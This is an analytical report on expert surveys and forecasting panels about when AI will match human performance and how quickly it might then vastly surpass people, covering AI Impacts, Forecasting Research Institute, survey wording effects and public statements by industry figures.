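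The median researcher thinks that once machines overtake people, they probably won't pull far ahead within two years but probably will within thirty. These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2061 to 2047. Most of that move came after 2022, following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The new systems seem to have changed researchers' minds about when machines will overtake people, but not about what happens next. The stable answers could reflect a settled opinion, or a tendency for people without a firm view to pick the same round numbers.

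Researchers disagree widely about the intelligence explosion argument, and the medians don't reflect this. The disagreement appears in both the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the 2023 results from AI Impacts.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
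| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

In 2023, 53% of respondents thought the argument had about an even chance or better of being right. With 299 answers, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the true share could be below half.

The question about vastly better machines is flawed because it covers machines that are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a system no better than a human professional would qualify if it cost a thousandth as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, machines that started out slightly cheaper than people would be about a thousand times cheaper after five years. The median estimate of only 60% within thirty years therefore suggests that most respondents ignored cost and answered about capability.

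Forecasts also depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions after becoming able to do most jobs as well as a typical person. That starting point is closer to human parity. Across all 170 respondents, the median estimate was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Among respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 respondents came from that list, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence and were the most eager to reply. People who choose to work on general AI probably expect more from it than their colleagues do.

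### The edition published in September 2026

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth edition of its survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving had moved earlier again, to 2042. Portfolio's article covers the answers on dates and risks, but not those on what would happen after such intelligence arrives.

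Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of human-level AI tend to put it about 25 years away, whenever people make them. The dates from the AI Impacts surveys don't fit that pattern, since they were 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

Even the newest survey answers predate nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series of interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom fear human extinction. These interviews do not fill the gap, because the interviewers found participants through their own contacts and members of safety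 teams are overrepresented.

### What the wording does to the answers

AI Impacts also asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the fourth edition, the answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task, although the two dates should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues found similar gaps in the earlier editions and do not know the cause. Respondents may have imagined more physical work when they thought about occupations, or become more cautious after considering particular jobs such as surgeon.

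A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half the researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and the pooled answer was 17 years. It asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The questions about what follows parity all ask for the probability within a given number of years, which consistently produces later forecasts. If AI Impacts had instead asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of vastly better machines, the median researcher might well have expected them sooner.

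Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers requires further choices. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some milestone by 2040 at 90%, 60%, 55%, 10% and 5%. The average, which AI Impacts uses, is 44%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after 2040. The median is 55%, so a forecast based on it reaches 50% before 2040.

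Low response rates could also bias the surveys' results. About 15% of the people contacted took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and those who find AI alarming or exciting may be more likely to reply. Grace, who leads the surveys, gives several reasons in *FAQ* to think this bias is small. The invitations do not mention risk, most respondents received $50, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result did not come from a few worried people. But even a representative sample of AI researchers can be wrong about AI's future, and Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

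### The record of forecasting panels

Every few months, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher standard than matching a typical person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

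The panel has tended to underestimate AI progress, at least on benchmarks. Panelists forecast the length of the tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. During the survey, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, already within the range of the median forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. The institute had seen larger errors in a 2022 tournament with different participants. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters in the tournament had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts an 8.6% chance.

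The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4 percentage points a year. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Alpöge announced in 2026 would qualify if mathematicians accept it. Volunteers certified the computer-checked version, but Common Dreams called the claim unverified. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had expected AI to need 27 years to solve problems of this kind, though they may have been considering a system working without guidance from a mathematician like Alpöge.

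One early success would not refute a 60% forecast, but most of the errors were underestimates of AI progress, so it would be reasonable to expect AGI somewhat sooner than the panel's median date. The errors are weaker evidence about the period after parity, because they come mainly from mathematics and programming, where automatic checks make progress easiest. A forecaster could underestimate AI in those fields and still be right that it will take decades to surpass people in management or medicine.

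The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, panellists expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. But the scale measures effects on society, and a technology could transform society without surpassing people.

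Some forecasters expect far more than the panel does. The AI Futures Project bases its predictions on a model of AI research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes large weaknesses in the project's earlier method, which used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Nobody knows what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project has since revised the method. According to the title of its November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All". A model makes it easier than a survey does to see where a forecast comes from, but its result still depends on judgements like the one about the required horizon.

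### Whether researchers expect a breakthrough first

If existing methods cannot take AI beyond human level, parity could last until someone finds better ones. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates most of the evidence on mathematics and research automation. The meaning of "scaling" is also unclear, since developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

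In October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers a similar question. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough and 19.4% thought they were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence. So roughly one researcher in six apparently thinks that current methods may reach human level but will not go far beyond it. These researchers have reason to expect progress to stall near human level, but AI at that level could help find the missing breakthrough.

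The same survey shows how little researchers agree about the current state of AI. About 22% said AGI already exists, and 26% said recursive self-improvement does. Yet METR's assessment of Anthropic that month found that the most important parts of the work still depended on people. The disagreement may be mostly about words, because Cybernews defined recursive self-improvement as needing little human intervention without specifying how little. The sample is far too small to show whether opinion has changed since the 2025 survey.

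### The missing question about permanence

None of these surveys asked whether machines would stay ahead of people permanently, and the longest period any of them asked about was thirty years after parity. The answers about vastly better machines also don't show whether respondents were comparing them with unaided people or with people who have AI tools or enhanced brains.

The nearest substitute for a question about a permanent AI lead is AI Impacts' question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the 2024 edition, the median chance was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18%. Because the question is about survival and power, researchers who expect machines to surpass people permanently but go on obeying them would give a low answer, as would those who expect machines never to surpass people. The 10% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower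 limit on the chance researchers would give to a permanent lead.

A better survey could include a question on whether AI would still outperform people using AI tools after a century or more. The answers would show what researchers believe, but their expertise would be of limited help because a forecast that far ahead depends as much on wars, laws and human biology as on machine learning.

### Three statements in November 2026

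In November 2026, soon after Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann Hypothesis, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving." Common Dreams reports that he expected AI to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, and warned that people might lose control of a system 1,000 times more capable than they are. The first standard is close to the usual definition of superintelligence, but the second has no clear meaning without a scale. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, uses a third, AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Outlook India notes that there is no agreed threshold for superintelligence.

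Wang can see unreleased models, so his opinion deserves some weight. He also runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, which benefits if investors and recruits believe that superintelligence is near. His call for caution may not run against that interest. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so.

Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and was certain that it would later exceed all humans together. A system could meet the first standard and still be far from the second. In October, before Alpöge's announcement, only 5.9% of researchers in the Cybernews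 survey thought that superintelligence existed. Like Wang, Musk has a commercial reason to describe AI as powerful.

Yann LeCun denied that superintelligence had arrived or was imminent, citing physical tasks that robots still cannot do. His standard includes understanding the physical world and learning new skills in it, so success in mathematics counts for little. He also has a commercial interest, having left Meta to found a company that develops an alternative to language models.
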